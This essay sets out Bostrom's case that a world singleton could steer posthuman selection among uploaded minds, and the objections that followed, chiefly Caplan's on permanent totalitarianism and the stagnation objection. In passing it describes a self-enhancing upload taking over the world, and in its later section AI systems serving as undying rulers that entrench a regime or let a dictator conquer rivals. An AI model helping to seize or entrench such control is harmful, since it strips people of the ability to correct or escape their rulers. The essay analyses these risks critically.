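# Early objections to a world singleton as the remedy for posthuman selection

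## The argument for a singleton that steers evolution

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, was using the word in this sense by the late 1990s. In 2004 he argued that if people learn to run minds on computers, competition among those minds might slowly remove consciousness, leisure and everything else that makes a life worth having, and that in that case only a singleton could stop it. Over roughly the next ten years, critics, and in some cases Bostrom himself, objected that such an agency might become a permanent tyranny, stagnate, lack any right to rule, or fail everywhere at once, and that nobody could create it without a ruinous war.

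The argument depends on uploading, a technology that does not exist. An upload is a mind that runs on a computer, built from a brain scan detailed enough to reproduce how that brain works. Anyone with spare hardware could copy an upload like a file, and the copy would start work at once, without a childhood. Uploads would vary, as people do, and traits that helped them gain resources and make copies would become more common. Posthuman selection is this process of uneven survival and copying among uploaded, enhanced or artificial minds. It could run far faster than biological selection, because each human generation takes about fifteen years to mature.

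Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, a survey of the ways in which humanity might go extinct or lose its potential for good, sketched the argument in an appendix of eleven short steps. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, gave it in full. He had circulated a draft in May 2001, and he later revised the printed essay: the version on his website cites work from as late as 2009, so some of its finer points may be younger than 2004. The main line, from selection to taxation to a singleton, is already there in the 2002 appendix. Reduced to premises, it goes like this:

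1. Left to itself, selection among posthuman minds may lead to a world that contains nothing of value.
2. Nobody can reliably prevent the minds that would bring this about from arising.
3. So anyone who wants to avoid that world has to change which traits pay, in such a way that valuable kinds of mind hold their own.
4. A state or other local power that does this gives up some growth, and in time loses out to rivals that do not.
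5. A singleton has no rivals to lose out to.
6. Therefore, if premise 1 describes where things are really heading, only a singleton can prevent it.

### Where selection might lead

Bostrom does not quite expect the worst of evolution, but he rejects what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that its past progress gives good grounds for expecting more. That progress, which produced creatures with language and a sense of humour, may have been luck, and observers could not tell this from their own history. If life died out early on 99.9 per cent of the planets where it began, observers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken rise. Even if the rise was close to inevitable, the conditions that drove it may not last.

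One such condition is that humans reproduce slowly and do not much care about reproducing. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, and hardly anyone does. Bostrom thinks this is why incomes have risen for two centuries, although the economist Thomas Malthus predicted that population growth would cancel every gain. Neither limit would apply to uploads. Their numbers could double in days or less, faster than any economy grows, so a state that promised every new copy a minimum income would very quickly go bankrupt. Expanding into space would not help for long, because unchecked copying is exponential, while even settlers travelling at the speed of light would add territory only as some power of the elapsed time. Average income would fall towards subsistence, leaving little to spend on anything unprofitable.

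In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, the mindless outsourcers, engineers learn to isolate single faculties of uploaded minds and connect them to faculties from other minds. Modules that conform to a common standard work together better and earn more. An upload that once did its own arithmetic starts buying time on a specialised module, then pays for a language module to express its thoughts, and eventually leaves its personal decisions to an executive module that scans its goals and manages its assets. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans: they may enjoy it, but they are less efficient and lose out to competitors. The result may be a highly complex economy in which no one is conscious, much as a corporation today is complex without having feelings beyond those of its staff. Bostrom objects to this outcome because no one would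 be there to benefit from the wealth, not because the economy would run on silicon.

This can happen only if splitting minds into separate modules is efficient. Bostrom concedes that it might not be. A mathematics module may need to be tailored to its language module, and both to the executive module, in which case roughly human-like combinations would win. But he sees no reason to be confident of that, because human minds may be the best design only within the limits of human neurons, which would no longer apply. The scenario also requires that consciousness make a mind less efficient, or at least that it not come automatically with intelligence. People were debating this on SL4, a mailing list about superhuman AI, when the essay went online. Jeff Medina argued that removing felt experience from a mind would gain nothing, since blind people are no fitter than sighted people. Michael Wilson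 (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, replied that a mind restricted to what humans would recognise as subjective experience would be substantially less efficient than one designed without the restriction. Neither had much support beyond analogy and intuition about design.

In the other scenario, all work and no fun, the winners are still conscious but do nothing except work, on tasks as dull as improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Art, friendship, sex, games, philosophy and parenthood draw on dispositions that were adaptive for our ancestors but may not be adaptive for creatures that copy themselves.

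An obvious reply is that seemingly useless behaviour is common in nature, so it must aid survival or reproduction somehow. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a costly signal, which peahens can trust because only a fit bird can grow and carry one. Music and jokes may have similar origins, and posthuman minds would also have qualities to advertise. Bostrom grants that such displays could persist but gives reasons to doubt it. Much display in nature serves sexual selection, and uploads need no mates. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would reveal its qualities more efficiently than a poem, just as lenders already rely on bank statements more than on expensive watches. Costly signals also need not be worth preserving; chiefs among the Kwakiutl of the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying great wealth. These points undermine certainty that play will survive, but they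 do not show that it won't, and Bostrom does not claim that they do.

### Prevention, and what to do instead

Bostrom calls an agent eudaemonic if it keeps its consciousness and its interest in activities valued for their own sake. A fitness-maximizer gives up whatever does not help it gain resources or copy itself. The simplest policy would be to prevent fitness-maximizers from ever coming into being. This would probably work against copying errors, because software can check that a copy is identical to the original before anyone runs it, and engineers could encrypt a replicator's instructions so that a random change would almost certainly destroy the machine.

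But new kinds of mind arise less from random error than from minds maturing, learning, picking up ideas, enhancing one faculty and not another, and swapping modules. Nobody can foresee what all the combinations will do. A society could shut off these sources only by banning experiment and enhancement and freezing its institutions, which Bostrom regards as undesirable in itself. Besides, some of the founding population would already have the preferences that the policy is meant to keep out. Bostrom assumed that at least a few people now alive would gladly give up leisure, or outsource their minds, if that helped them multiply. In the discussion that Wilson joined, Sebastian Hagen remarked that turning himself into an all-work mind might well be among the first things he would do after uploading. Wilson took this willingness as an argument for Bostrom's singleton, unless a rival safeguard then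 under discussion on the list would work instead.

The remaining option is to change the fitness function, which is the relation between an agent's traits and how fast its kind spreads in a given environment. Laws and taxes are part of the environment, so every society already shapes the fitness function, mostly without meaning to. Evolutionary steering means changing it on purpose so that eudaemonic agents persist. A government could ban outsourcing, which would be simple but wasteful, because outsourcing is assumed to be the efficient way to do many jobs. Bostrom thinks it would be better to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continued only where it brought the greatest returns. A government could also restrict what non-eudaemonic entities may own, or combine these methods, with separate tax codes for eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents and a ban on the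 most dangerous designs.

Bostrom wants to protect the total quantity of resources held by eudaemonic agents, or at the very least to keep it from falling to zero. He would therefore welcome an unfeeling robot that owns property and makes everyone richer, even if its share of the economy grows.

Bostrom gives three reasons why taxes are necessary, in answer to the free-market objection that people who value music already pay for it without a tax on investment to make them buy more. First, property rights are imperfect. Highly productive agents could rob less productive ones, by force or by influencing legislation, and nobody yet owns the resources of space. Second, eudaemonic agents may change their preferences or have descendants who do not share them. Third, the survival of a worthwhile world is a public good. A million people may all want one to exist in the far future, but each keeps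 his money because his own contribution would make no difference.

### A worked example

Bostrom gives no growth rates for the contest, but invented ones can illustrate it. Suppose that eudaemonic agents start out owning 99 per cent of everything, and that every agent earns 5 per cent a year on what it owns. Fitness-maximizers reinvest all their earnings, so their holdings grow by 5 per cent a year. Eudaemonic agents spend a fifth of their earnings on things like concerts and holidays, so their holdings grow by 4 per cent.

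Each year the fitness-maximizers' wealth, as a ratio to eudaemonic wealth, rises by a factor of 1.05/1.04, a little under 1 per cent. The two are equal when that factor, compounded over *t* years, has cancelled a lead of 99 to 1:

(1.05/1.04)^*t* = 99, so *t* = ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.04) ≈ 4.595 / 0.00957 ≈ 480 years.

The fitness-maximizers gain slowly at first, owning only 2.6 per cent after a century and about 9 per cent after 240 years. They own half after 480 years, and by 960 years the original shares have reversed.

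Copying makes this process much faster. Suppose the growth rates of the eudaemonic agents and the fitness-maximizers are still in the ratio of four to five, but the eudaemonic agents double every 12.5 days and the fitness-maximizers every 10. The fitness-maximizers then gain 0.02 doublings a day. If the eudaemonic agents start with a lead of 99 to 1, or about 6.6 doublings, the fitness-maximizers catch up in about 330 days.

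With the yearly figures used earlier, a tax of one fifth on the fitness-maximizers' gains would cut their growth from 5 per cent to 4 and keep the shares at 99 to 1 for as long as the tax lasted. The rate could be lower if the government gave the proceeds to eudaemonic agents, who invested them. The rate needed to hold the shares steady would then be one fifth of the eudaemonic share of all wealth, which is 19.8 per cent at the start and 10 per cent if each type owns half.

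The example also shows that "losing" is ambiguous. During the 480 years before the two types are equal in wealth, eudaemonic wealth grows about 150-million-fold, and nobody gets poorer. Bostrom distinguishes two ways one type can outcompete another: it may take over the other's resources until the other dies out, or it may merely grow faster, so that the other's share shrinks while its numbers hold steady. He calls even the milder outcome a disaster, because the fitness-maximizers would use up space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. In 2002 he had been more guarded, writing that whether the milder outcome counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much potential it wastes.

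A reader who cares more about how existing people fare than about unfilled galaxies can accept the arithmetic without great alarm, but only as long as property rights hold and there is unclaimed territory to grow into. Growth of that size cannot continue in a finite region, and once it stops, neither type can gain without the other losing.

### Why a local power is not enough

Suppose that one region imposes the levy and an equally rich neighbour does not. If fitness-maximizers already own nearly everything next door, the neighbour grows at 5 per cent and the taxed region at 4, so after 480 years the neighbour is 99 times as rich, as in the earlier calculation for agents. If the neighbour instead starts with the same mixture of 99 to 1, it is about twice as rich after 480 years and 99 times as rich after 960.

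Selection now acts on the powers themselves. Bostrom expects the eudaemonic powers to become marginal or extinct, or else to give up their policies. A government that foresaw its own decline might cut back on eudaemonic living straight away, producing the effects of selection before selection had acted. On this reasoning, a local power can steer evolution without falling behind only where steering also maximises its output, which subsidising leisure does not do.

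This step turns a case for taxes into a case for a singleton, and it is less secure than the arithmetic makes it look. A faster-growing neighbour harms the taxed region only if it can take what the region owns, or if the unclaimed resources outside both of them matter. Where borders hold, the region could keep its concerts indefinitely, though its share of the world would shrink. Premise 4 therefore depends on Bostrom's earlier doubts about property rights. Those doubts are reasonable when one side is 99 times richer, and there are not yet any rights to enforce over the resources of space. Still, "only a singleton" is a strong conclusion to rest on doubts. Bostrom considers one other route, a "detour" through war to a stable alliance that protects its eudaemonic members, but he counts that alliance as a kind of singleton too.

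### What counts as a singleton

In a mailing-list message of November 1998, Bostrom (1998) was still looking for a good definition of a singleton, but was already clear that it need not have a single mind. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2006) defines it as a single decision-making agency whose powers include preventing any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and exerting effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

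The levy in the example needs both control of taxation, to collect it, and supremacy, to prevent anyone from setting up a tax haven. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies, or alien civilisations within reach, because selection could then act through competition among them. For the same reason, a singleton that settled space would have to keep control of its settlers. Bostrom suggests giving every colonising machine, and all its progeny, a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws.

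Many arrangements could have the two powers. Bostrom mentions a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and an upload that enhances itself and takes over the world; the evolution essay adds a stable alliance of leading powers. A moral code that enforces itself could also qualify. Such a code might include a rule that adherents give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people followed it and could check on one another, holdouts would find it in their interest to join. Even a spontaneous convergence of all advanced cultures on the same basic values would count, since Bostrom uses "agency" broadly enough to cover all those cultures together. All these forms could solve global coordination problems. A singleton may be as internally varied as a liberal democracy, and a machine singleton might only guarantee a few background conditions, so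 discreetly that the people living under it hardly noticed it.

Several replies to the objections depend on this breadth, since an argument that a world bureaucracy would be rigid and meddlesome does not apply automatically to an alliance or a moral code. But the breadth gives the defender limited help, because these gentler-looking forms qualify only if they are as hard to escape as the others. A moral code too vague to settle a tax rate, or an alliance that members can leave when it suits them, lacks the two powers and so cannot do what premise 5 requires.

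### What the argument leaves open

Bostrom saw no strong reason either for or against treating a future of mindless outsourcers as the default, and his abstract for the 2004 printing describes global control of evolution as the only possible remedy "under certain conditions". He adds at the end of the essay that even if selection does lead to disaster and only a singleton could avert it, what to promote now is a separate question, because a singleton would lower some risks and might raise others, including the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime.

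Two of Bostrom's claims point the other way. In 2002 he warned that the process might be impossible to stop once it had begun, so near-term choices could decide the outcome. In the paper that lists the disadvantages of a singleton, he also said he thought intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form one eventually, though someone could accept that forecast and still fear the result.

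The objections of the following decade fall into three groups. Some critics accept every premise but argue that the remedy's drawbacks are too great: a singleton could become a permanent tyranny, stagnate for lack of competitors, or rule over people who never gave it the right to. Others doubt that it would work, since its mistakes would affect everyone and nobody outside it could correct them. Still others think that the world cannot get there, or not without a war as bad as anything the singleton was supposed to prevent. Critics in the first group have to weigh the drawbacks against the harm of unchecked selection, so they need a view on how likely premise 1 is to be true, which Bostrom left open. Critics who say that a singleton would fail or could never come about don't need such a view, because if they are right, a singleton is no remedy however bad the alternative is.

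## The risk of permanent totalitarianism

In his note defining a singleton, Bostrom explained how the oppressive global regime he had warned of could become permanent. A singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control let it stop all internal challenges before they grew. Unlike a bad state, a bad singleton has no neighbours that may invade it, take in its refugees, or show its people how else they could live.

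Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, developed this worry into an argument about how dictatorships end. He posted extracts from a draft on the economics site Econlib (2005), and the finished chapter, "The Totalitarian Threat", appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan objects to any proposal to unite the world's countries against a great danger, which includes Bostrom's as well as calls for world government to deal with terrorism or the climate. He does not discuss uploads or posthuman selection.

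### Totalitarian and authoritarian rule

Caplan argues that a totalitarian government aims to change human behaviour radically, turning people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. People do not want to change that much, so the government threatens them with harsh punishment and makes the threats believable by carrying them out on a huge scale. The regimes also imprisoned or killed people who could not comply even if they wished to, since an aristocrat cannot acquire working-class parents and a Jew cannot become an Aryan. Caplan derives the usual list of totalitarian features from the same aim: an ideology that covers everything, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of the media and the army, and central command of the economy. By the estimates he cites, the Soviet government killed about 20 million civilians, the Nazis about 25 million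 and Mao's government in China about 65 million, nearly half of them in the famine caused by the Great Leap Forward.

Authoritarian governments are dictatorships too, but they do not try to remake the people they rule. Caplan's example is China under Deng Xiaoping, who kept the dictatorship after Mao but reduced ideology's role in daily life and in practice returned farming to private hands. Authoritarian governments have often lasted a long time, and Caplan thinks they may still be the most common kind of government. Many provide reasonable prosperity, so they can let their citizens see other countries without much damage to morale.

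Caplan's estimates cover only totalitarian rule. They exclude a singleton that left private life mostly alone but could never be voted out. An estimate of the risk of permanent dictatorship of any kind should therefore be higher than his.

### How the regimes ended

The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and Caplan asks whether they were bound to fail or merely unlucky. If they were bound to fail, nobody needs to fear stable totalitarianism (total political control that lasts for many generations or forever).

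Caplan finds no sign that Nazi Germany was failing from within. Once Hitler was dictator, he faced no serious opposition at home, and only a crushing military defeat removed his party from power. Popular pressure did not push him to overreach, and his own generals favoured a less aggressive policy. Caplan concludes that a more cautious Hitler would have remained dictator for life.

Stalin and Mao ruled for life, and their systems softened only after they died. Nikita Khrushchev, who won the struggle to succeed Stalin, killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers and let some anti-Stalinist writers publish. Party members who had believed in Stalin heard from their own leaders that he had been a tyrant. Khrushchev's colleagues eventually removed him and stopped public discussion of the party's mistakes, but they did not return to mass murder. As the leadership aged, reliable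 veterans of the Stalin years became harder to find, and in 1985 the party chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. His moderate reforms soon went further than the system could survive. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989, and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. China's system softened within a few years of Mao's death in 1976.

Caplan rejects the common Western explanation for all this, that communism did not work and had to change. He argues that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people to death, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. The new leaders could have gone on accepting the loss of lives and wealth, but they were unwilling to. He calls the underlying difficulty the problem of succession, meaning that a regime has to make sure each new leadership is as committed as the last. He thinks the communists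 handled it carelessly, since the Politburo, the party's top committee, could have considered only hard-liners in 1985, and Mao could have had Deng killed.

The cases show that extreme misery was not enough to bring these governments down, but economic failure may still have harmed them. Caplan's own explanation of why the heirs lost faith depends on how much better other countries were doing.

### The dilemma, and the way out of it

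Totalitarian governments limited contact with foreigners, but news got in, and senior officials were especially likely to see for themselves that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Caplan thinks this knowledge was probably the most important reason new leaders so often changed policy.

A regime can try to protect its future leaders from such knowledge by cutting itself off, as Albania did under communism and North Korea still does. Caplan expects this to work for a few generations. But totalitarian economies already have trouble growing and learning, and they make very little progress without ideas from abroad. Eventually the regime's neighbours become strong enough to remove it at little risk to themselves. The regime must therefore either expose its future leaders to demoralising influences or fall dangerously far behind.

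A totalitarian world state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its officials would have no better-run country to compare it with. Stagnation might even help the regime survive, because officials can ban all change more easily than they can ban only the changes that threaten it. George Orwell's *1984* describes another arrangement, in which a few totalitarian superstates divide the world. Each would only have to keep up with rivals as stagnant as itself. Caplan thinks this could also last, though a province might break away from one of the superstates, liberalise, and make the rest look bad.

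Caplan quotes Orwell's list of the ways a ruling group can fall. Outsiders may conquer it, it may govern so badly that the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group may form beneath it, or it may lose the will to govern. A world state has no outsiders to conquer it, and if Caplan is right about foreign comparisons, its rulers are less likely to lose their will. Mass revolt and a split among the powerful remain possible. Caplan has some evidence that revolt is unlikely, since the starving did not overthrow Stalin or Mao, but he says little about splits.

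### Screening the next leaders

Caplan agrees that better surveillance, such as Orwell's telescreen, a television that watches its viewers, would help a regime find dissidents, but he doubts that it would make the regime last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The people who ended the system were party insiders who had kept their doubts to themselves.

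Caplan worries more about technologies that would find or prevent such doubts. Brain scans might expose sceptics before they were promoted, and new psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them much less productive. Political orientation is partly heritable, so a regime could use genetic tests to keep critical and independent people out of the party. A more ambitious regime could take over reproduction and raise loyal citizens in state orphanages. Longer lives for leaders would also help a regime last, because they would seldom need to be replaced. He thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition.

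A hypothetical example shows why these technologies matter so much. Suppose a regime changes leaders every 20 years, or 50 times in a thousand years, and each change has a 90 per cent chance of producing a fully committed leader. The chance of 50 successes in a row is 0.9^50, or about half of 1 per cent. If screening raised the chance of success at each change to 99 per cent, the regime's chance of lasting the thousand years would rise to about 61 per cent. Longer lives would help nearly as much, even without screening. If each leader ruled for 200 years, the regime would need only five successes, and 0.9^5 is about 59 per cent.

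Caplan admits that technology's effects are hard to predict. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people in the Soviet bloc learn about the outside world and organise. He also expects that a regime with a docile population could do without much of the old brutality, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He does not want to ban the new technologies, and says it would be madness to make everyone die of old age to avert a small risk of murder by the secret police a thousand years from now. He would let individuals use them freely, but he would watch governments closely. Parents choosing their children's genes would want many different things, whereas a government might want conformity.

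That recommendation is hard to reconcile with evolutionary steering. A singleton that taxed fitness-maximizers and protected eudaemonic agents would have to find out what kind of mind each agent had and control which kinds could multiply. These powers closely resemble the ones Caplan most wants to keep from governments. Uploading, the technology that makes posthuman selection possible, would make matters worse because it may also largely solve the succession problem. An uploaded ruler would not age, and officials could restore him from a saved copy if he began to have doubts.

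However, Bostrom's reasons for thinking that dangerous minds cannot be prevented also apply here. Minds change as they learn and mature, and nobody can foresee all the results, so a ruling class of uploads would drift unless it stopped learning. Bostrom thought a good society would lose too much by freezing its institutions, but a tyranny might gladly freeze them, particularly if it had no rivals.

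### Caplan's estimates

Caplan ends by giving probabilities for his claims, to show what he means by a serious risk. The risk is that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more.

| What one assumes about the next thousand years | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond what he knew when he wrote | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not decrease | 0.1% |
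| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to use it as they like | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Control over screening changes Caplan's estimate by a factor of a little over three, and the number of countries changes it by a factor of 250. Much of the larger contrast follows from the definition, because a totalitarian world government can hardly exist while the world still has as many independent countries as it had in 2008. The contrast is therefore a weaker case for keeping the world divided than it looks, and the low figure is poor evidence of what protects people from tyranny. Caplan's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of totalitarian rule for a millennium if the world unites is more informative.

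Caplan's figures also limit how likely he could consistently have thought unification was. If the risk is 25 per cent with unification and 5 per cent overall, the chance of unification is at most 5/25, or 20 per cent, even if there is no risk without it. Yet in the same chapter Caplan calls it likely that world government will gradually emerge over a few centuries. If "likely" means more than even odds, his overall estimate should be above 12.5 per cent. Perhaps he was thinking of a loose world government that left countries formally independent, or perhaps he did not check the numbers against each other. Bostrom, who thought a singleton more likely than not, would also arrive at more than 12.5 per cent if he accepted the 25 per cent for every kind of singleton, though he had good reasons not to.

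A one-in-four risk of permanent totalitarianism is less alarming when spread over a thousand years, even for a government that Caplan expects to begin as a democracy. If the world government has the same chance of turning totalitarian for good in each of 40 generations of 25 years, a chance of about 0.7 per cent per generation is enough to produce 25 per cent over the whole period. The total is so much larger because nothing reverses a lapse once it has happened. Among separate states a lapse can be temporary, as it was in Germany, where foreign armies ended Nazi rule.

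Caplan wrote on Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that crusades against global warming and asteroids would end in totalitarianism, and that anyone the chapter made afraid for their own future was taking him too seriously. This is consistent with his 5 per cent estimate, which covers a period far longer than a lifetime. He also acknowledged that his numbers are much less exact than estimates of asteroid impacts. His figures are one economist's considered guesses, most useful for showing which assumptions his fear depends on.

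### Whether a democratic world government would be safer

In correspondence with Caplan, Bostrom raised the possibility that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the existing system of states does. While there are several powers, one might subdue the others, and a democratic union could prevent that by forming first.

Caplan replied in a footnote that major moves towards world government will happen democratically or not at all. If that is right, a democratic union protects people against a danger that hardly exists. The union also creates a new danger, because it has at least a modest chance of becoming totalitarian, and no free country would then be left as a safety valve. Bostrom had suggested that a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might let one country or bloc subjugate the rest, but Caplan doubted that anyone could keep a monopoly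 on the technology long enough to do so.

Caplan and Bostrom therefore disagree about how likely a world government is to end in totalitarian rule, and how likely a divided world is to end the same way. If a world government has a 25 per cent chance of ending in a millennium of totalitarian rule, it is safer only if a world that stays divided for now has a higher chance of the same outcome. If a good constitution could reduce the world government's risk to 2 per cent, a 3 per cent danger of conquest in a divided world would be enough to justify a world government. Caplan gives some historical evidence that governments can decay, but none that establishes how likely a world democracy would be to do so, and Bostrom had no measure of the danger from conquest.

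Readers of the draft argued about this on Econlib. Herb Kahler thought some form of world order was inevitable, and he favored a planned democracy whose constitution divided and limited its powers over an empire that arose by accident and force. He added that a would-be despot usually needs a foreign enemy to justify extraordinary powers, and that a world federation would not have one. A reader who signed as James replied that many countries already have documents requiring politicians to limit their own power, and that governments readily disregard them. He expected officials to do so even more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go.

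In their introduction to the volume, Bostrom and Cirkovic treated Caplan's concern as legitimate but held that someone could take it seriously and still favour certain new forms of global governance. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on existential risk, made a similar concession in the essay *Singleton*. He thought that a single world government would help with most large dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, but that a stable world tyranny armed with mass surveillance would itself be an existential risk. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on Bostrom's later proposal to give a global government the power to contain dangerous technologies, sides with Caplan and concludes that such a government would probably increase existential risk overall.

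### What the historical cases can support

Caplan concedes that his cases are few and not independent. The governments of the Soviet bloc fell together, so he counts their collapse as basically one observation. Military defeat ended Nazi rule within weeks of Hitler's death, so the evidence on succession comes mainly from what happened after Stalin and Mao. Two softer successors are enough to show that succession is a real problem for totalitarian regimes, but too few to show how often it would recur.

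North Korea only partly fits Caplan's argument. Power there passed from father to son in 1994 and again in 2011, and neither heir dismantled the system. This supports his view that isolation prolongs a regime's life, but he also expected freer neighbours to overwhelm an isolated regime in the end. North Korea now has nuclear weapons, which make it dangerous to attack however poor it is. Caplan himself noted that Stalin acquired the bomb quickly by putting it ahead of everything else in the economy. If backward regimes can defend themselves in this way, totalitarianism may also last in a multipolar world, and a world state would add less to the danger than he supposed.

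The absence of foreign countries might not keep officials loyal. They would still know that earlier generations had lived differently, unless the regime also controlled what people knew about the past, as Orwell's does. They could also compare provinces, since some would be better run than others. Kahler's point about enemies applies here too. Caplan calls Orwell's argument that hostile states help one another keep up ideological fervour interesting, and a world state would have no rivals to help it in this way. He does not say whether this loss would outweigh any loyalty gained from having no foreign countries.

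### A state is only one kind of singleton

Caplan writes about a government with a leader, a party and promotion through the ranks. Bostrom also counted as singletons some arrangements, such as a self-enforcing moral code, that have no ruler to replace and no Politburo in which a secret sceptic could rise, so Caplan's 25 per cent estimate does not apply to them.

A singleton without a succession problem still isn't safe, because it lacks one of the things that ended tyrannies in the past. A cruel or stupid moral code that punished everyone who questioned it might last longer than any dictator. Bostrom hoped that a good singleton would deliberately maintain different societies within itself, which would also give its citizens the comparisons that Caplan values. But a singleton that had turned bad would have good reason to stop maintaining those societies.

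A defender might propose a singleton that only taxes fitness-maximizers and keeps the peace, leaving everything else to local governments. Caplan discusses a similar idea for the environment. He thinks a world environmental agency with enough power to reach its goals would end up running much of its members' domestic policy, because environmental rules affect so much of the economy. Evolutionary steering would reach further, into how minds reproduce, what they may own and which faculties they may buy from others. A steering authority could still be liberal, but a constitution or its own design would have to limit its power, because the task itself does not.

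### Whether any regime can be permanent

There is a simple mathematical argument that no regime lasts for ever. If the chance of failure in each generation never falls below some fixed figure, however small, the chance of surviving shrinks towards zero as the generations pass. The regime in the earlier example, which replaced its leader successfully 99 per cent of the time, had a 61 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting ten thousand.

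Tim Worstall, another reader of the draft on Econlib, drew the opposite lesson from history. He pointed to ancient Egypt as a state that lasted for thousands of years without outside pressure to change, and expected a world government to be stable for the same reason. Egypt is a better example of durable authoritarian rule than of totalitarianism, since the pharaohs had neither the means nor, as far as anyone knows, the wish to remake human nature. Its central government also broke down more than once. Still, the example is some evidence that isolation can keep a political order recognisable for a very long time.

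The mathematical argument assumes that the chance of failure does not keep falling. A regime that bred docile subjects or perfected its screening might become less likely to fail with each generation, and its chance of lasting for ever need not then be zero. Bostrom's remark about perpetual stability rests on this possibility. Nobody has observed a regime that kept becoming more secure without limit, or shown that one could not exist.

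Caplan's estimate requires totalitarianism to last only a thousand years, though he suggests that an eternity of it might be worse than extinction. The difference between a very long tyranny and a permanent one means little to the people who live under it, but it matters a great deal to Bostrom's argument. If a tyranny collapsed after two thousand years, the survivors might still have nearly all of the future before them, whereas selection that had removed every conscious mind would leave no survivors to recover. The tyranny could cause a comparable loss only if its effects outlasted it, which might happen if it had altered its subjects so thoroughly that by the time it fell they no longer wanted anything else.

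### Rulers and officials that do not die

More recent work considers AI, which affects the succession problem even without uploads or longer human lives. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, draws on Caplan's chapter. It observes that AI systems do not die, so rulers could use them to keep an oppressive regime unchanged for millennia. It adds that such systems could give a dictator economic and military advantages that nobody else could challenge.

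Caplan's account assumes that people run the regime. A human leader has to die or retire, and his successor comes from a group of officials whose real opinions are hidden and change when they learn about life elsewhere. A regime that left its decisions to an AI system with fixed aims would not need a new leader. If other AI systems did the work of the police, the army and the ministries, there would also be fewer human officials whose doubts mattered. The regime would therefore change leaders less often, with a lower chance of failure each time.

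AI might also ease the other half of the dilemma, which is that an isolated regime falls behind because it cannot borrow ideas from abroad. If its own AI systems could supply the research, it could isolate its people and still keep up with its rivals, so a single country might become permanently totalitarian in a world of many powers. These possibilities support both sides of the exchange between Bostrom and Caplan. A world government that turned bad would be harder to escape, as Caplan feared, but the present system of states would also be a weaker safeguard than he thought, particularly if the dictator with the best AI could conquer everyone else.

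80,000 Hours also suggests that the victims might be AI systems. If they can suffer, an oppressive state could deny them any protection and use them for its own ends. In the future Bostrom described, where most minds run on computers, this could happen to nearly the whole population.

These arguments concern what AI would make possible, and no regime has yet tested them. They depend on the assumptions that a ruler can give a system aims precise enough to last, that the ruler can verify the system has adopted them, and that nobody will need to replace the system. A regime that updated its systems would face a kind of succession each time, because someone would have to judge whether the new version was as loyal as the old one. If it never updated them, it would avoid that risk, but it would have to rely on the judgement of its first systems for whatever happened over the next thousand years.

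## The loss of competition and the risk of stagnation

A singleton could stay mild, even democratic, and still stagnate, because it would have no rivals to keep it improving. Stagnation can take at least three forms. Technology may stop advancing, cultures may grow alike, or institutions may stop reforming, leaving bad laws and useless agencies that nobody can or will replace. A society can suffer from one of these without the others. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite but proved unable to reform its economy, and the modern world has gained a great deal of technology while losing many of its languages.

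Slow technical progress would be hard on people waiting for a cure, but a civilisation with millions of years ahead of it could tolerate the delay. Output that grows by only 0.1 per cent a year still doubles about every 700 years. A loss of variety is more serious for Bostrom's argument, since he wanted a singleton to protect the many activities that people value for their own sake. Frozen institutions are worse still, because a society has to be able to reform before it can fix anything else. They would also help a tyranny to last, as Caplan argued.

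### What rivals correct

Bostrom himself supplied much of the case against his remedy. His note defining a singleton lists the processes that limit the damage when one state among many goes wrong. Competitors may overtake it, other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Foreign science and technology may filter in, and the sight of more flourishing societies may inspire reform or revolution. None of this would happen to a bad singleton. Bostrom does not discuss which failures each process corrects, though these differ a good deal from one process to another.

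The threat of being overtaken mainly pushes states to reform their institutions. Prussia began to abolish serfdom in 1807, a year after Napoleon had destroyed its army. The same threat makes governments care about technology, but it doesn't increase cultural variety and may reduce it, because states that fall behind tend to copy the winners. Outside intervention can remove a government that its own people cannot, as Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia removed the Khmer Rouge in 1979. But intervention is a crude remedy, and states rarely invade a country because it is stagnating.

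Emigration puts pressure on institutions and also preserves variety, since people who leave can continue elsewhere the way of life their government suppressed. Armstrong, in *Singleton*, asks whether the governments of the Eastern bloc would have fallen without the mass exodus of their people. Borrowed technology makes up for little besides technical backwardness. It may even delay reform, because a government that can import machines has less need of the institutions that would invent them. The example of other societies can change both institutions and culture, but its effect is hard to measure. Armstrong wonders whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without revolutionary France next door, and thinks it might have done so faster or not at all.

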